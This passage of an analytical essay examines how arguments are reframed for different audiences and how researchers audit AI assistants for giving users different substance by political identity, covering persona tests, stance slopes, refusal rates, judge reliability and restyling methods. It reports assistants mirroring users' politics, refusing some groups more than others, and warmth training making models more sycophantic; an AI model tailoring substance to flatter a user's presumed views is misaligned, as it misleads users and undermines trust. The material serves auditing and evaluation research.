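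Some of the participants' written comments were about scope. One participant chose the conservative message because "the end goal is the same". Another rejected it as "too disingenuous", even though it might work better in some communities, and objected that environmental problems are global and shouldn't depend on putting America first. That objection is reasonable, because national pride is a good reason to clean up American rivers but a weak one to cut emissions that flood another country. The liberal message also included the point that pollution falls hardest on poor communities, so its readers would have more reason to begin the clean-up there than readers of the conservative message.

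As Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla acknowledge, the study probably overstates how many people would do this in real life, because nobody had to deliver the message to conservatives in person. The choice also wasn't purely about values. Many who rejected the liberal message said its phrase "greedy corporations" would antagonise the audience, which is a matter of tact. Some who rejected the conservative message likewise found its tone pushy. Participants also explained their choice after making it, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made on other grounds.

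An earlier, simpler comparison by Feinberg and Willer found a difference in the same direction. Among people who had already judged a reframed argument the more persuasive of two, 80% of liberals and 94% of conservatives said they would send it to the other side. Neither study offered what Rawls recommends, a reframed message that opens by admitting that the speaker has a different reason. It would be useful to know how many of the reluctant liberals would have accepted such a message.

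### When listeners apply the reason to other questions

If the official wins a driver over with "users should pay", she still believes it after the vote. When he asks her to support cheaper buses, she may ask why passengers shouldn't pay what their journeys cost. He can disagree with her without embarrassment if he openly offered the principle as hers, but if he presented it as his own, he has to explain why he has abandoned it.

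Other reasons could also support worse conclusions. In their 2019 review, Feinberg and Willer mention opponents of immigration who say that immigrants contaminate the purity of the nation. Their own purity argument for universal health care, which refers to diseased Americans, is uncomfortably close to this. A reader could conclude from it that everyone needs a doctor, or that healthy people should keep away from the sick. The argument also gives a stronger reason to cover people with infections than people with cancer or a broken leg.

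They report a related fear that appealing to an opponent's values might reinforce those values, so an advocate could win on one issue but lose ground on another. Their experiments on marriage, health care and military spending each measured opinion on only one subject, so they can't show whether this happens. It may not, because the audience already holds the value and an argument can appeal to it without giving it more weight. But Slothuus's Danish readers gave more importance to the considerations their article had stressed, so a speaker who dwells on a value may well increase its weight, at least for a while.

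A listener doesn't have to apply a principle everywhere. She can support charging drivers for roads while keeping public libraries free, because children need libraries and she values their education more than making readers pay. Drift becomes likely when the speaker has given her one reason and no competing reason to weigh against it.

### When reframing preserves the position

A speaker who wants listeners to support his actual position, and not just its name, can check a reframed argument against these conditions:

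- The new reason favours the policy over its likeliest rivals, not only over doing nothing, and does so about as well as the original reason did.
- It covers roughly the same people and cases and calls for measures of roughly the same size.
- New facts and likely amendments would move the listener in much the same direction as the speaker.
- The speaker believes the facts he cites and believes that they connect the reason to the policy.

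If an argument falls short on scope, the speaker can often repair it by adding the missing consideration. The official could tell drivers that people should pay for the road space they use and that he also wants a discount for those who can least afford it. Some drivers will like the charge less when they hear this, but those who still support it will be supporting the version he means to introduce. "Protect the historic centre" is harder to repair, because it gives no reason to prefer the charge to a lorry ban. Once he adds such a reason, like the delays that cars cause, it becomes the main argument for the charge.

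A speaker can meet all four conditions and still deceive people about himself. He doesn't need to state his private motives in every speech, but he shouldn't claim a value he doesn't hold, and he should say that he doesn't hold it when listeners are likely to rely on his holding it. A mayoral candidate who will set next year's charge should therefore be more open with voters about his values than a campaigner in a referendum on a charge whose terms the law has already fixed.

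## Measuring differences of substance between answers to different users

Anyone in the invented city who suspects the official of telling drivers one thing and parents another can compare his speeches. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is harder to check because it writes a new reply for each user, usually in private. It does this with a language model, a program that has learned to write replies from vast amounts of text. If a driver and a parent both ask whether the city should adopt the congestion charge, neither sees the other's answer.

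A researcher can see both answers by playing both users. The basic test has four steps:

1. Write one question and keep it word for word the same.
2. Write several personas, the user identities that the model will meet, which differ only in the respect under study.
3. Put the question to the model many times as each persona.
4. Compare the answers that different personas get, and check how much the answers to any one persona differ among themselves.

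The first step matters because a slanted question can change the answer whoever asks it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and also how immigration depresses wages. Even an assistant that ignored who was asking would answer these questions differently. In another part of the study, the researchers kept the question the same and changed only a short biography before it, for example by making the user conservative instead of liberal. Any difference between those answers comes from the biography or from chance.

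The question should also have the same correct answer for every user. "Would I have to pay?" has different correct answers for a driver and a cyclist. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call an identity relevant when the correct answer can't be determined without it. By this definition, a user's politics are irrelevant to how much traffic the charge would remove. They might be relevant to "How should I vote, given what I care about?", so a test of that question would have to allow for some differences.

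It helps to include a user who reveals nothing as a control, because a gap between the answers to liberals and conservatives doesn't by itself show which group's answers moved. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used this control in an experiment with six assistants and 7,500 conversations, 50 for each combination of assistant, topic and persona.

### From wording to recommendation

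Two answers about the charge can differ in several ways, and each calls for its own measure.

| What differs | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | One answer says "20%" and the other "a fifth" | Length, reading level |
| Claims | Only one answer mentions the $5 a day | Overlap and contradiction between claims |
| Considerations | Both mention the $5, but only one treats it as a reason against the charge | Share of answers that use each consideration |
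| Confidence | "The city should adopt it" or "the city should probably adopt it" | Stated probability |
| Willingness to answer | One user gets a recommendation, and the other gets a list of arguments | Refusal rate for each persona |
| Recommendation | "Adopt it" or "reject it" | Slope of stance on identity, rate of reversed conclusions |

Every row except the first is a difference of substance. The lower rows usually matter more to the user, but a difference in one row doesn't imply a difference in another. For example, the official once gave residents identical facts but the opposite recommendation. An assistant could give two users the same recommendation but almost entirely different facts.

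### Stance and identity

To compare recommendations, researchers score each answer's stance on a fixed scale. On Timoneda's scale for abortion, 0 means that it should be illegal without exception, 5 is a balanced compromise and 10 means that it should be legal in all cases. The personas get numbers too, from −2 for a strongly conservative user to +2 for a strongly liberal one. The slope of stance on identity is then

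slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x is the persona's number, y is the stance of the answer, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It gives the average change in stance for each step along the identity scale. If the two scales run in the same direction, a positive slope is evidence of mirroring.

Timoneda points out that three very different systems can have the same average stance. Suppose a stance of 0 means rejecting the congestion charge and 10 means adopting it in full, and that opponents of the charge are coded as −1 and supporters as +1.

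| | Answer to supporter | Answer to opponent | Average stance | Slope | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0% |
| System B | Refuses (scored 5) | Refuses (scored 5) | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| System C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

All three systems would look neutral in an audit that reported only the average, even though System A never gives anyone a 5. The slope distinguishes System A from the other two, and the refusal rate separates B from C.

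Answers can differ between personas even when the slope is zero. If strong supporters and strong opponents both get a 3 while undecided users get a 7, the best straight line through the answers is flat. The size of the difference that a slope represents also depends on how many personas there are. A slope of 1 means a difference of 2 points between the extremes if the personas run from −1 to +1, and 4 points if they run from −2 to +2. The average for each persona is therefore worth reporting as well.

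Another measure is the rate of reversed conclusions, the share of matched pairs of answers that fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues calculate it for pairs of questions that differ in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", but it also works for pairs of personas. It is easier to explain than a slope, since a reversal means the two answers support different sides. However, it counts a move from 5.1 to 4.9 as a reversal and ignores a move from 10 to 5.1. Small scoring errors near the midpoint can therefore change the rate a lot. In their study, the rate for written answers from seven models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on which of three judges did the scoring.

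### When only some users get an answer

System B scores 5 only because somebody decided to give refusals a 5, even though declining to judge between two sides isn't the same as judging them equal. There is a case for scoring refusals this way, since a user who gets arguments for both sides and no verdict may think the truth lies in the middle.

Timoneda separates positions from refusals by whether the assistant presents a view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" takes a position, while "I can't take sides, but here are the arguments" is a refusal. A further category covers answers that state one side as plain fact. Users may not notice the distinction between a position and a refusal, but it affects the results. On abortion, DeepSeek V4 Flash refused in about three-quarters of its answers. Its slope was 1.53 among the answers that took a position and 0.36 when refusals were included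 and scored as 5. Including the refusals therefore made an assistant whose positions varied sharply with the user look fairly steady.

Scoring refusals as 5 can also exaggerate mirroring. On climate change, Google's Gemma 4 refused mainly users who were sceptical of the science. Its other answers scored high, so counting the refusals as 5s added lower scores for sceptical users and raised its slope from 0.20 to 0.69.

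Leaving refusals out causes a different problem, because the users who get answers may not be comparable. Suppose an assistant writes a draft with a stance of 8 half the time and 4 the other half, whoever is asking. It sends every draft to opponents of the charge but refuses to answer supporters when the draft is a 4. The supporters' answers average 8 and the opponents' average 6. This difference looks like mirroring, although the assistant didn't adapt its drafts to the user.

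Timoneda deals with this using bounds that Lee proposed in 2009. In the example, opponents get twice as many answers as supporters, so half of the opponents' answers are surplus. Removing the highest half leaves an average of 4 and a gap of 4 points between supporters and opponents. Removing the lowest half leaves an average of 8 and no gap. If changing the persona from supporter to opponent only ever adds answers, the gap in cases where both would get one must lie between 0 and 4. (Here it is 0.)

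The bounds are useful only when refusal rates are fairly similar. GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 90% of its answers to strongly liberal users and 76% of its answers to strongly conservative ones, and the bounds put the gap in what those answers recommend between 3.53 and 3.66 points. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 5% and 35% of its answers, respectively, and the gap could be anything from −0.43 to 4.57. For Claude, the difference in how often each group gets an answer is a clearer finding than any difference in what the answers recommend.

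Some researchers retry refused questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues resubmitted biography questions up to five times and excluded those that never produced a usable answer. Retrying gives more data, but an ordinary user may not ask six times, so the refusal rate on the first attempt matters too. Even after retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the models they tested, gave usable ratings for only 59% of the questions, and it failed more often with conservative personas. The researchers left it out of that part of the analysis.

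### What the answers contain

Stance scores and reversal rates don't show which facts an answer leaves out. A person or another language model can compare the facts by splitting each answer into separate claims and matching them across answers.

Suppose a supporter and an opponent each get an answer containing ten claims, six of which appear in both. There are 14 different claims, so the overlap is 6/14, or about 43%. Both answers recommend adopting the charge, so comparing only the recommendations would show no difference. Whether the difference in claims matters depends on the eight that appear in only one answer. If they are extra details about buses and asthma, neither user has missed much. But if only the opponent learns about the $5 a day, the supporter lacks a fact that might change her mind.

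Matching sentences between answers needs strict rules. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) instructs a model to pair two sentences only if they address the same specific claim, not just the same topic, and can both be true. "Traffic would fall by a fifth" and "traffic would barely change" address the same point but can't both be true, so they count as a conflict instead of an overlap. The model must also skip doubtful pairs, which avoids false matches but will make answers look more different than they are.

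Even with good matching, the overlap depends on how finely someone divides the text into claims. If they split each of the six shared claims in two and leave the others whole, the overlap rises to 12/20, or 60%, though neither answer has changed.

Some measures ignore unmatched claims. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of how well models reproduce public comments on proposed American regulations, divides the number of claims on which the model and real commenters agree by the number on which they agree or disagree. By this measure, the two answers about the charge score a perfect 6/6 as long as nothing conflicts, whatever each answer omits. The number of claims also matters when researchers pool several personas. In *DOCKET*, a model writing as a law firm tended to produce 15 to 30 claims and one writing as an individual 10 to 20, so the law firm had more influence on the combined score. Researchers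 can avoid this by scoring each persona separately and then averaging the scores.

A model that compares whole answers can also mistake tone for substance. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) instructs its judge to compare the substantive points made to each persona and to note where one persona got a refusal. If an answer sounds open-minded but contains a concrete recommendation, the judge should focus on the recommendation. This is sensible, because an assistant can tell both a supporter and an opponent that reasonable people disagree, and then advise only one of them to vote for the charge.

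### Equal quality with different content

Zhang and colleagues use a measure called personalization bias, which they take from earlier work by Vijjini and colleagues. It is the average distance between each identity's score and the average score of all identities:

PB = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − s̄|

Here n is the number of identities, sᵢ is the model's score for identity i and s̄ is the average score. If a model answers 84%, 80% and 76% of questions correctly for three identities, the average is 80% and the personalization bias is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues calculate it for 18 identities, using accuracy as the score on some tests and how often the model refuses harmful requests on another.

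Comparing accuracy across personas is a reasonable way to find out whether some users get worse answers, but it can't show whether users get the same answers. Suppose a test has ten multiple-choice questions. The model gets the first eight right for one persona and the last eight right for another. Both score 80%, so the personalization bias is zero, although the two personas got different answers to four questions.

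The answers can differ even if they are all accurate. An assistant might tell one user that the charge would cut traffic by 20% and another that it would cost some poor commuters $5 a day. Both answers would score 100% for accuracy, and the bias would again be zero.

The measure can also be above zero even when identity makes no difference. Distances from an average are never negative, so random errors don't cancel out. If 18 identities had the same true accuracy but each measured score contained a random error of about one percentage point, the personalization bias would typically be about 0.8 points.

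### Separating personas from chance

*Place Matters* (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on legal questions in late 2024 and found that identical questions often got different answers, even with randomness set to its minimum. It asked each question ten times and evaluated only the most common answer. This makes sense for finding a model's typical errors, but it loses information about differences between personas. If an assistant recommends the charge to a supporter ten times out of ten and to an opponent six times out of ten, the most common answer is the same for both.

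It is better to keep every answer and compare pairs of answers to the same persona with pairs of answers to different personas. Suppose two answers to the same persona contradict each other 12% of the time, meaning that one recommends adopting the charge and the other recommends rejecting it, while two answers to different personas do so 30% of the time. The 12% is the noise baseline, the contradiction expected without any change of persona. The remaining 18 percentage points are the excess associated with the persona.

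These rates could arise if the assistant told supporters to adopt the charge in 54% of its answers, told them to reject it in 11%, and took no side in the rest, with the adopt and reject rates swapped for opponents. The chance that two answers to supporters conflict is then 2 × 0.54 × 0.11, or about 12%. The chance that an answer to a supporter conflicts with one to an opponent is 0.54² + 0.11², or about 30%. Reporting only the 30% would overstate the persona's effect, because about 12% of pairs conflict even when the persona is the same.

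The 18-point gap could still be due to chance if there were only a few answers. One way to check is to shuffle the persona labels among the answers many times and recalculate the gap each time. If shuffled labels rarely produce a gap of 18 points or more, chance is a poor explanation. Answers from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so the shuffling should keep them together. Timoneda collected three scored answers per conversation on each main topic and checked that the findings held after allowing for this similarity.

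For stance scores, there is a more general version of the same idea:

total variance = average variance within personas + variance between the personas' averages

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose supporters get a 7 or a 9 equally often, and opponents get a 1 or a 3 equally often. The variance within each persona is 1. The two personas' averages are 8 and 2, each 3 points from the overall average of 5, so the variance between personas is 9, which is nine-tenths of the total variance of 10.

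Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, use this decomposition to separate a model's variation under one fixed prompt from its sensitivity to 300 different versions of the prompt. They also warn that an average near the centre of a political scale doesn't prove a model is centrist, because random guessing can produce the same average. System C in the earlier table could be such a case. If it gave every user a 0 half the time and a 10 the other half, it would average 5 for both personas, but the variance within each would be 25. It wouldn't be mirroring its users, but its advice would be very poor.

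### Whether the test resembles real use

The simplest persona is a label, such as "I am conservative". It makes a clean comparison, but few people introduce themselves to an assistant this way. Timoneda's users instead reveal their views over seven messages. For instance, a mildly sceptical user in the climate conversations says that predictions of doom keep getting pushed back while regular people pay for climate policies.

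Conversations are more realistic than labels, but in them users supply arguments as well as identities. An assistant that then discusses the cost to ordinary people may be responding to the argument rather than to the user's identity. It may also be staying consistent with its earlier replies, which remain part of the conversation. Because labels and conversations have different weaknesses, a difference that appears with both is more convincing than one that appears with either alone.

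When answers don't differ, the assistant may have ignored the user's politics or failed to notice them. To distinguish the two, Timoneda asks each assistant afterwards to place the user on a scale from conservative to liberal, or from unionist to pro-independence when the topic is Catalonia. The placements generally followed the personas' views, but GPT-5.5 gave a number in only 4 of 250 climate conversations, so the check provides little evidence of whether it noticed users' politics on that topic.

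The answer format also affects the result. Multiple choice is easy to score, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used only multiple choice in their biography test. Elsewhere in the study, they compared multiple-choice and written answers from seven models. The two correlated at only 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. Debevc and colleagues found that making a model reason in writing before it chose an option systematically changed its measured position. Written answers are the better guide to what users get, since people mostly read an assistant's prose. A researcher can also see which facts are missing only in written answers.

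### Checking the judges

Most research teams can't read thousands of written answers, so they use language models to score them, and people then need to check the scores. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues took the median score from three model judges, without telling them which model or version of the question had produced each answer. On 200 answers that people also scored, the human and model scores correlated at 0.85, and 95% were within one point of each other. But the scale had only five points, and the human and model scores were on the same side of it for just 80.5% of the answers, so the judges were better at finding average shifts than at counting reversals.

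Timoneda's two judges classified 93.9% of answers the same way, but they could have agreed and still been wrong. Timoneda also compared their scores with a human's on 700 answers from a pilot study. Both judges gave a stance score to 145 of these, and 78% of those scores were within one point of the human's. They excluded the other 555 as refusals or disputed cases, but the human had scored 203 of those at 6, which suggests that many supposed refusals leaned slightly to one side. The pilot covered one assistant and one topic, and that assistant never argued for restricting abortion, so the comparison can't show how well the judges score conservative answers.

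Some judging errors don't affect a comparison of personas. Timoneda's judges scored about half a point below the human on average, but the slope would stay the same if that gap were equal for every persona. An error that affected one side more than the other would change the slope, so judges should agree with people on the answers to each persona, not only on average.

Judges can also make mistakes because they lack context. Timoneda's users pressed for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, and most assistants replied "Yes" or something equally short. The judges saw the reply without the question, and in many cases one scored "Yes" as neutral while the other scored it as a defence of Nazism. When Timoneda rescored these replies in context, an apparent difference between the answers to two personas disappeared.

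*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) distinguishes a judge that gives different verdicts when it repeats a comparison from judges that are each consistent but disagree with one another. Averaging repeated scores can reduce the first problem, but it won't show which of two consistent judges is right. Timoneda's judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also two of the assistants under test, so they could have favoured their own answers. The main findings held with either judge alone, which makes such favouritism an unlikely explanation for them.

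### Fair and slanted emphasis

Confidence is hard to measure with these tools because a stance scale tends to mix it with the position. "The city should certainly adopt a smaller charge" and "the city should probably adopt the full charge" could both score 7. Asking the assistant for a probability would separate the two, but users seldom ask for one, and the number might not match the confidence the assistant's prose conveys.

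Differences in emphasis are even harder to measure. Suppose an assistant gives a parent and a cleaner the same ten claims about the charge. The parent's answer opens with three paragraphs on asthma and mentions the $5 in its last line, while the cleaner's does the reverse. If the recommendation is also the same, the measures in the earlier table may all show no difference, yet the parent may stop reading before she reaches the cost. Suppose two other answers share only six of their ten claims, but both state the main benefit and the main cost clearly near the top. This second pair would score worse on overlap, although its readers are probably better informed.

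Counting claims doesn't work here because it gives every claim the same weight. A better test, already applied to the official's speeches, is whether a conclusion still holds once the considerations he left out are included. Researchers could test an assistant this way by giving some readers its original answer and others a version with a missing or buried fact moved to the top. If many readers changed their minds, the original emphasis was probably slanted, at least for them. But this would require an experiment on people, and both Timoneda and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. The result would also depend on the readers, since a $5 charge that hardly matters to a parent with a good salary could be decisive for a cleaner.

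## Whether adaptation can be limited to presentation

In June 2026 OpenAI added a personal-finance feature to ChatGPT, and its announcement compared two answers to the same request about saving money. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) points out that both answers recommend spending less and automating savings, but the personalized one also uses the user's salary and location.

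A common hope about personalization is that an assistant can fit its tone, vocabulary, length and examples to a user without changing the substance of its answer, meaning the claims, considerations, confidence and conclusion. Much personalization clearly meets this standard. Putting advice in bullet points, for example, doesn't usually change the advice. Examples are harder to classify because they look like presentation but may be part of the argument.

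### The argument that examples are part of the substance

A critic of the hope could argue as follows:

1. Examples and emphasis change how much weight people give each consideration.
2. People who give the considerations different weights can reach different conclusions.
3. So an assistant that adapts its examples and emphasis can change its users' conclusions, and this is not mere presentation.

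Slothuus's Danish newspaper experiment gives some support to the claim about weights, but his later work with Leeper suggests that emphasis has little effect on its own.

Changing the weight people give a consideration changes their conclusion only if they were already close to changing their minds, as in the weighted sums for the congestion charge. Among a million users, though, even a small shift in weight will change many people's conclusions.

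The argument goes too far because it counts anything that can change a reader's mind as substance. By that standard, the length of an answer is also substance, since some readers will stop before they reach the drawbacks. Leaving out examples wouldn't help, because a bare statistic also affects how much people care. The argument shows only that every answer influences its readers, whether or not it is adapted. Personalization allows that influence to differ between users, including according to what they already believe.

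### One question, two users

A defender of adaptation can reply that only an answer's material considerations, confidence and recommendation need to stay constant. A consideration is material if leaving it out or burying it would change many readers' conclusions.

Suppose a school pupil and an accountant both ask whether the invented city should adopt the charge. The assistant uses the same facts and verdict for both, and drafts these answers.

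| | Pupil | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A fee for driving into the centre at busy times | A peak-hour charge for using central roads |
| Benefit | One car in five would be gone from the street outside your school | Central traffic would fall by 20% |
| Cost | One low-income commuter in ten would pay $5 a day | One low-income commuter in ten would pay $1,250 a year |
| Recommendation | The city should probably adopt it, though it is close | The city should probably adopt it, though it is close |

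The change of vocabulary is harmless, but the different examples can change what each reader concludes. A 20% cut across the centre doesn't mean a 20% cut on any particular street, so the pupil's answer contains a possibly false claim that the accountant's doesn't. Even for a commuter who does pay on 250 days, $1,250 a year sounds like more than $5 a day, so the accountant may give the cost more weight.

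Both faults are easy to repair. The assistant can ask the pupil to picture five cars at a traffic light in the centre and then imagine one of them gone, and it can give the accountant the percentage. It can tell both about the $5 a day. The repaired answers still differ in vocabulary and imagery, but they are less personal than the drafts, because some of the details users would notice most, such as the pupil's own street, changed the substance.

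Length can also vary a good deal. "Probably yes: it would cut central traffic by a fifth, though one low-income commuter in ten would pay $5 a day" gives the verdict, some doubt and both material considerations in one sentence. If there were eight considerations instead of two, a one-sentence answer would have to omit some, and the assistant should probably tell the user so.

The reply therefore passes the test, but it depends on someone deciding which considerations are material, and these vary from reader to reader. If the assistant makes a separate list of them for each user, it is adapting the substance as well as the presentation. To keep the substance fixed, it has to use one list for everybody, which must include whatever would matter to a sizeable minority.

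### Identity-Robust Generation

In January 2026 Zhang and colleagues turned a similar idea into a procedure called Identity-Robust Generation, which withholds irrelevant facts about the user until the model has written the content of its answer. One of their test questions begins "I am a high school student" and then asks what the sign of the covenant is for Jewish males. The procedure handles it in four steps:

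1. A program finds the phrases that describe an identity, here "high school student" and "Jewish". A language model judges whether deleting each phrase would change the information needed for an answer. The user's schooling is irrelevant, but "Jewish" is not.
2. A model deletes the irrelevant phrase, and the assistant answers the question that remains.
3. If the developer wants personalization, a model receives this neutral answer along with the user's identity and may change only the presentation, such as the reading level.
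4. A further check compares the restyled answer with the neutral one. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer.

The researchers had reason to think this would work. When they told Llama 3.3 who was asking, its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions varied by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. But a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could separate true answers from false ones about equally well for every identity. The model seemed to represent the facts internally whoever was asking, but its answers seemed to reflect them more reliably for some identities than for others.

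Zhang and colleagues report that the procedure reduced identity-dependent disparities, measured as personalization bias, by an average of 77% across 18 identities and three models. The reduction was 89% on a test of general knowledge, 77% on factual accuracy, 73% on ambiguous questions and 57% on refusing harmful requests. These four figures average 74%. The 89% is largely due to one model, gpt-oss, whose bias fell from 4.48 percentage points to 0.25. On the same test, the other two models' bias fell by 53% and 63%. In every other case the bias started at about 1.5 points or less, so even large percentage reductions were small in absolute terms.

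Some reduction was almost inevitable, because once the procedure has deleted "I am a Muslim" and "I am unemployed", the two users are sending nearly the same question. Most of the remaining difference must come from chance or faulty rewriting. The finding that the deletions did little damage is more informative. The rewritten questions agreed with human judgments in 98.8% of 500 cases, and Llama 3.3 scored about as well as it did on questions that never mentioned an identity. One mistake was deleting "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

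Telling a model to ignore the user's identity is a simpler alternative but much less reliable. It reduced bias by 73% on general knowledge but by only about 10% on factual accuracy and ambiguous questions, and it increased bias by 32% on harmful requests.

The 77% figure applies to the neutral answers, before restyling. The only restyling Zhang and colleagues tested was adjusting the reading level for a high-school student and for someone with a PhD. The full procedure changed the reading level substantially and kept bias low, while a plain instruction to adapt the style increased bias on two of three benchmarks. This result is encouraging, but reading level is among the easiest things to change without affecting the substance.

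The benchmarks also have right answers, or at least a right response to a harmful request, while there is no known right answer to whether the city should adopt the charge. A check on meaning might also pass a restyled answer that makes the $5 easy to miss among paragraphs about asthma, because every claim in the neutral answer is still there. The procedure also looks for identities that users state outright, but Timoneda's users revealed their politics gradually over several messages, so there is no single phrase to delete.

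### Restyling a finished answer

Zhang and colleagues' procedure restyles text after it is written. Having the model write in the desired style from the start would be quicker. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) compared the two methods while producing conversations for training language models. They defined 12 response styles, including compact expert prose and a gentle tone for stressful topics, and tried them on 604 conversations with 1,489 replies. A language model then judged whether each new reply had the same content as a reference reply written without an assigned style.

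| Method | Same content | Recognisably in the chosen style |
|---|---|---|
| Restyle the finished reply | 96.9% | 67.1% |
| Write a new reply in the style | 37.6% | 75.7% |
| Write a new reply with no assigned style | 44.6% | 35.1% |

Restyling an existing reply kept the content 96.9% of the time, compared with 37.6% when the model wrote a new reply in the assigned style, but restyling produced a weaker style. Most of that gap came from writing a new reply at all. When the model wrote another reply with no assigned style, the content matched only 44.6% of the time, so the style accounted for about 7 points. In a separate pilot with 1,000 conversations, the style seemed to matter more. Two ordinary replies to the same message agreed 59.6% of the time, while an ordinary reply and a styled one agreed 40.0% of the time.

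This makes restyling more attractive for an assistant. Two users who ask the same question can get different facts by chance, and restyling one finished answer for both removes that difference, along with any effect of style on the facts. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate. A model that adds warmth after writing the answer has less opportunity to change the facts.

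Restyling has practical drawbacks. In another of Doan and colleagues' tests, restyled replies kept their content 93.0% of the time, but the software had to use the original for 35% of replies because restyling had lost a passage it was supposed to protect. Restyling also preserves any slant in the original answer, so it can make answers consistent without making them fair. The evidence is also limited because a single language model made all these judgments, and a judgment of "same content" is weak evidence of which points a reply stressed.

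### Fixed evidence, different decisions

Even if an assistant keeps the content fixed, its users may not reach the same decisions. Rahman and colleagues tested this with 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using real data with the companies' names hidden. The researchers had chosen companies that could defensibly be ranked in any order. Participants then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked them again.

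The software assigned the AI's ranking by rotating through all six possible orders, whatever the participant had chosen. The AI always drew on the same company information and made its case in the same six stages, such as defending its top choice and comparing it with the second. The researchers varied two other things independently:

- Style personalization matched the AI's way of writing to the participant's personality. Extraverts, for example, got exclamation marks and emojis.
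- Context personalization tied every reply to a fact about the participant's life, such as her job, age, income or household, and used her values to frame the argument.

Each kind of personalization went to half of the participants, so 60 people got both and 60 got neither.

Among participants who got context personalization, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who didn't. Context personalization also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). With style personalization, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes, and style personalization had no detectable effect on movement towards the AI's ranking.

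So people's decisions can change even when the evidence and the recommendation stay the same. An auditor who compared only claims and recommendations would have found little wrong, since a language model that read the transcripts rated the coverage of the evidence as equivalent. But the emphasis varied. The participant's occupation and strongest value determined which criterion the AI put first, and the AI might tell her that she would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip".

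The result counts less against the narrower claim that an assistant may adapt its tone. But the experiment can't show that tone is harmless. The estimate for style is compatible both with almost no effect on whether people changed their ranking and with nearly triple the odds that they did. A ten-minute conversation also can't show what happens when someone talks to a congenial assistant every day for a year.

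It is also unclear how much context personalization changed what people thought of the companies. Besides ranking the companies, participants rated how likely they were to invest in each one, from 0 to 100. These ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by about the same amount with context personalization (27.6 points) as without it (27.4). Perhaps many participants saw two of the companies as nearly equal, so a slight change was enough to reorder them. The investments were hypothetical, and the AI argued for one ranking throughout. Even with no personalization of either kind, 26.7% of participants changed their ranking. An assistant that set out both sides might have less influence, however it chose its examples.

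Participants who got context personalization said that the AI had influenced them more (5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46), but their ratings of its trustworthiness, likeability and correctness didn't detectably differ. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore probably miss the effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing users an unpersonalized version of the case beside the personalized one. This resembles Druckman's counter-frames, which worked fairly well on people.

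### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

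Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports an example from OpenAI's document. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets her correct them. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed instructions on style, arguing that style should follow each user's preferences, but it kept a firmer rule about objectivity. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

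This comes close to the claim that style may vary while substance stays fixed, but it doesn't fully settle what to do with a political identity that the user never stated. Suppose a user has complained about taxes for 20 minutes and then asks about the congestion charge. The objectivity rule bars the model from arguing from her presumed perspective, but the guidance on context allows it to use what it has learned about her priorities. A model that follows both may still have to decide whether to open with the cost to drivers.

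The job example doesn't help much, because nobody doubts that predictable hours matter to someone who has said they do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a similar complaint about the revision in general. He thinks many of the revision's new examples have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to avoid volunteering political opinions, to lean towards balanced information on political questions, and to be accurate and comprehensive on every topic. It also objects to models that argue more persuasively for one side, even subtly. This objection covers emphasis more directly than OpenAI's rule about perspective. But it concerns the balance between two sides, so two users could each get a balanced answer that contains different considerations.

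Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude, mostly gives factors to weigh. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rules itself. This should help in situations nobody foresaw, but it makes it hard for an outsider to predict how far Claude's guess about someone's politics may affect its answer.

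Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended, so it matters how they test them. According to Timoneda, OpenAI's political test uses about 500 prompts, each in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic's uses pairs of prompts that request opposing positions. Both tests use single messages and vary the slant of the request rather than the user's politics. An assistant could pass either test and still adapt to users whose politics emerge over a conversation, as GPT did on abortion in Timoneda's audit.

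### Explaining a recommendation through the user's values

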